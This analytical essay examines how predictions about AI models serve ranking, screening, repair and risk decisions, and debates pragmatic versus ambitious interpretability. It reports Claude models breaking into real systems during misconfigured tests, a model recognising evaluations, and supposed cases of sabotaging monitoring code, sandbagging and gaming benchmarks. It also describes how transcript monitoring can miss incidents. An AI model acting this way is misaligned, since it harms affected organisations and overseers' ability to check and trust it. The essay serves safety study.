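Predictions about AI models have at least four practical uses, which require different things of the predictor.

| Use | The decision | What the predictor has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | which of several models to use | their order on the user's own tasks |
| Screening outputs | which outputs someone should check | which outputs are more likely to be bad |
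| Repairing a fault | what to change in the model or its training | the effects of the change |
| Ruling out harm | whether to release a model or keep running it | behaviour in cases that nobody has observed |

Ranking models is the least demanding use of prediction. If a benchmark overstates every model's reliability by five percentage points, it still ranks them correctly. The ranking can go wrong when the errors differ between models, for example because one developer has trained its model on material resembling the benchmark. A buyer can guard against this without understanding the mechanisms, by privately testing the candidates on a sample of the work they will do. It is harder to rank models by how often they do something rare, because two models with very different rates may both never do it during the test.

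Screening also works without a mechanism. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. Neither stage required a theory of why a model would attack a company. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar severity.

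An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three of the incidents. It had left out a set of transcripts in which the model also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks. The larger search found the known incidents again, which suggests that it works, but mainly for incidents like those four. A transcript in which a model did something harmful without leaving traces of internet access would have stayed among the other 98%.

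Rare faults also make screening laborious. Suppose one output in 100,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 90% of harmful outputs but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In ten million outputs, the probe flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and about 100,000 harmless ones, so a reviewer would read more than a thousand flagged outputs for each harmful one. If a slower check then catches 90% of the harmful outputs that reach it and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones, about 81 harmful and 100 harmless outputs remain, which one person could read in a day or two. But the slower check cannot recover the ten harmful outputs that the probe missed, which hardly matters if they are rude replies but might matter a great deal if they are workable plans for a weapon.

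Some screening failures are unrelated to how well anyone understands the model. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological risks. Better knowledge of the model's internals would probably not have exposed the gap sooner, but routine checks on the classifiers might have.

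### Repairing a fault

A developer who uses a predictor to fix a fault may make the predictor unreliable without fixing the fault. Suppose that a probe for lies detects the hesitant wording that usually accompanies them. If the developer trains the model until the probe no longer flags its answers, the model may learn to lie fluently. To know what a change will do, the developer needs an intervention, though a crude one is sometimes enough.

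In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describes a crude intervention that worked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a perfect record on Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour, but it had also become much better than earlier models at recognising tests. The researchers therefore steered it during the tests by subtracting the difference between its activations on a prompt like "you're in a test" and on one like "you are talking to a real user". The model apparently stopped treating the tests as tests, so the researchers could again measure how it behaved, without needing to know how it recognised a test or what it did with that information.

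The results of such an experiment still need careful interpretation. Joshi and colleagues accept that steering lets a researcher control a model's behaviour, but point out that one direction may mix several concepts. If a model misbehaves more after the subtraction, it may have been hiding its tendencies, or the subtraction may have removed some of its caution. A comparison with random directions, as in experiments that erase information, could rule out a general disturbance but not a loss of caution. Repairs can also be too narrow. Joshi and colleagues cite model edits that stopped working when somebody paraphrased the question.

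Other repairs depend on why the model did something. Nanda imagines catching a model that has put a serious security flaw into important monitoring code. It may have been confused or trying to escape oversight, and he doesn't expect anyone to respond properly without a rigorous account of what happened. The break-ins at Anthropic raised a similar question. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. If they simply believed what they were told, correcting the configuration might be enough. Anthropic concluded that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, so the fault was also in the models.

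Amodei describes an experiment in which one team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams tried to diagnose it. Several succeeded, some of them with the help of tools for studying the model's internals. This is encouraging, but measuring how much the tools helped would require a comparison with teams that didn't use them.

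### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which has moved from trying to reverse-engineer models to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. He argues that the method that worked on Sonnet 4.5 was a subtraction, and that the field's years of work toward a nearly complete understanding of models didn't help.

His team had a similar experience with sparse autoencoders, the networks that try to recover a model's features from its activations. In the first half of 2024, the team worked on improving how well autoencoders could rebuild activations in an interpretable way, and Nanda doubts that he learned much from it. The researchers then began to ask what they could do with the autoencoders. Autoencoders did worse than linear probes and steering, which are far simpler, at detecting or changing a concept the researchers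 already had in mind, but they did well at suggesting hypotheses when the researchers didn't know what was going on inside a model. GWAS have much the same strength, since geneticists can run one without knowing which genes matter.

Pragmatists therefore judge research by proxy tasks. They start from a goal for future AI, such as preventing models from recognising tests, and look for a measurable task on today's models that stands in for it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Nanda's team, recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting a model, training a probe or reading the model's written reasoning, and designing new methods only if those fail. Nanda still leaves room for curiosity, but his team aims to stop after two weeks and look for an objective task that can confirm what it has found, because he thinks researchers otherwise fool themselves very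 easily.

Comparisons with simple methods have made other results look less impressive too. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes for false denials did about as well as asking the model whether it had answered truthfully. But researchers can make such comparisons only on tasks where they know the right answer. A more complicated method might be most valuable when they don't know it, for instance when a model tells a lie that nobody deliberately induced and that reads exactly like an honest answer.

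Some critics object to the reliance on measurable tasks. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* describes keeping the tools of interpretability and judging them by a chosen metric as "quietly broken". A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that people can hardly ever say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them, and a rule that counted only benefits within ten years would have made things worse. This is a fair warning against judging research too early, but it doesn't help anyone choose between projects, since most research with no foreseeable benefit never becomes as important as Newton's.

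Studying networks' internals has, however, led to some practical improvements, and *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists several. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus invented a way to see which parts of an image a network was responding to, and used it to find a better image classifier than any before. The discovery of induction heads, which continue patterns that occurred earlier in a text, later led to better designs for a different type of language model. We can't tell from a list of successes how often such research succeeds, and these two improvements made models more capable, not safer. Still, they suggest that pragmatists could miss useful findings by insisting on a safety benefit at the start.

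Joshi and colleagues object more precisely that a proxy task is informative only if success on it rules out explanations under which a method would pass the proxy task but fail on the real goal. For example, the success of the subtraction on Sonnet 4.5's original tests fits two explanations. The subtracted direction may represent the model's belief that someone is testing it, in which case subtracting it should work on any test, or it may represent some artificial wording that the tests shared, and subtracting it will fail on a better-disguised test.

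They compare this with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Nobody can distinguish the filings by looking at them or weighing them, but a magnet will separate them. Similarly, more data of the same kind would not rule out either account of the direction, while a few tests written in an unusual style might eliminate one. As evidence of the danger, Joshi and colleagues cite probes that were built on sparse autoencoder features and failed under distribution shift. They regard this as a reason to constrain autoencoders better, not to abandon them.

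The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Joshi and colleagues grant that success on a proxy may be enough for exploration, but object to relying on it in safety-critical uses. They ask for a statement, which others can check, of what must stay the same for the result to carry over, and they don't require a complete mechanism. Nanda wants proxies that track the real goal, and his team could answer much of the objection by testing its methods on prompts where the likely shortcuts fail. Neither side can run such checks on a future model, because nobody can run that model yet.

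Amodei's case for deeper understanding is largely about those future models. He argues that behaviour is poor evidence about deceit, because a deceitful model would try to behave well, and compares behavioural testing to asking people whether they are terrorists. Developers also find jailbreaks only by chance, but if they could see inside the model, they might be able to block all of them systematically. In 2025 he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He called it basically unacceptable for humanity to have no idea how such systems work, and wanted Anthropic to be able to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

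He also acknowledged that much was left to find. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. Some of the 30 million features may also not match the model's real parts, as happened in Korznikov and colleagues' test of autoencoders. Nanda, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, now sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI models are thinking, and considers the most ambitious version of the project probably dead.

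Amodei may be right about what people need while Nanda is also right about what they can get. If so, developers would have to decide whether powerful models are safe without the kind of evidence the decision calls for.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic made a decision of this sort in August 2026, when its *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low, up from very low in the previous report. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and that the misalignment it knows about would probably do little harm. It thinks a model is very unlikely to have a severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere. It considers its safeguards likely to prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one if the misalignment affected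 the model's behaviour everywhere.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

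Behavioural evidence is most useful for showing that a model lacks an ability, which is the part of the argument that METR found most convincing. If a model tries hard at a long task and keeps failing, it probably can't do the task, and its results on easier tasks help to confirm this because abilities tend to rise together. The main exception is a model that fails on purpose, and Anthropic lists the possibility of stronger hidden abilities among the limitations of its report. Good behaviour is harder to interpret because different causes can produce the same record. A model may refrain from sabotage in ten thousand tests because it has no inclination to sabotage, because it recognises the tests, or because the tests never include the circumstances that would prompt sabotage.

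Reassurance based on a model's limited ability also stops being valid as models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers the danger that models will speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's best task-based tests of research ability had also saturated. A test that a model passes completely can show that the model has at least a certain level of ability, but it no longer sets an upper limit.

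Knowing the mechanism could have helped to distinguish the three explanations of good behaviour. Suppose researchers had traced how a model comes to refuse a chance to sabotage its monitoring, and found that the computation did not depend on whether the model classified the situation as a test. Its good record in tests would then be much better evidence about how it would behave in real use. If the computation did depend on this, they could try to remove the dependence, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, and test the model again. Even an incomplete account of the mechanism could help researchers find circumstances worth testing that nobody had thought of.

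None of this would be a guarantee. The model might have another route to sabotage, and finding every route may be impossible in practice. An explanation of the July models might also fail for their successors, because Anthropic acknowledges that relevant abilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. Researchers would have to check whether the same mechanism was still there, but they would at least know what to look for. With only a statistical predictor, they would have to wait for new behaviour to see whether the old pattern held.

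Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has made the models safer or only taught them to game the benchmarks. Cotra, who works with METR but was giving a personal view, thinks companies' claims are still too vague to verify, and that outside investigators should therefore form hypotheses about the risks, look for many kinds of evidence, and publish as much of it as possible so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions.

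Developers can also limit the damage a model could do, whatever its inclinations. A company can deny a model internet access or require a person to approve its changes to important code, just as a hospital can isolate a patient before anyone has identified the infection. Developers don't need to understand the model's motives to use these measures, but the measures must be strong enough that the model can't get around them. The misconfigured tests at Anthropic show that a barrier can be missing even when everyone believes it is in place and the model's instructions are written on that assumption.
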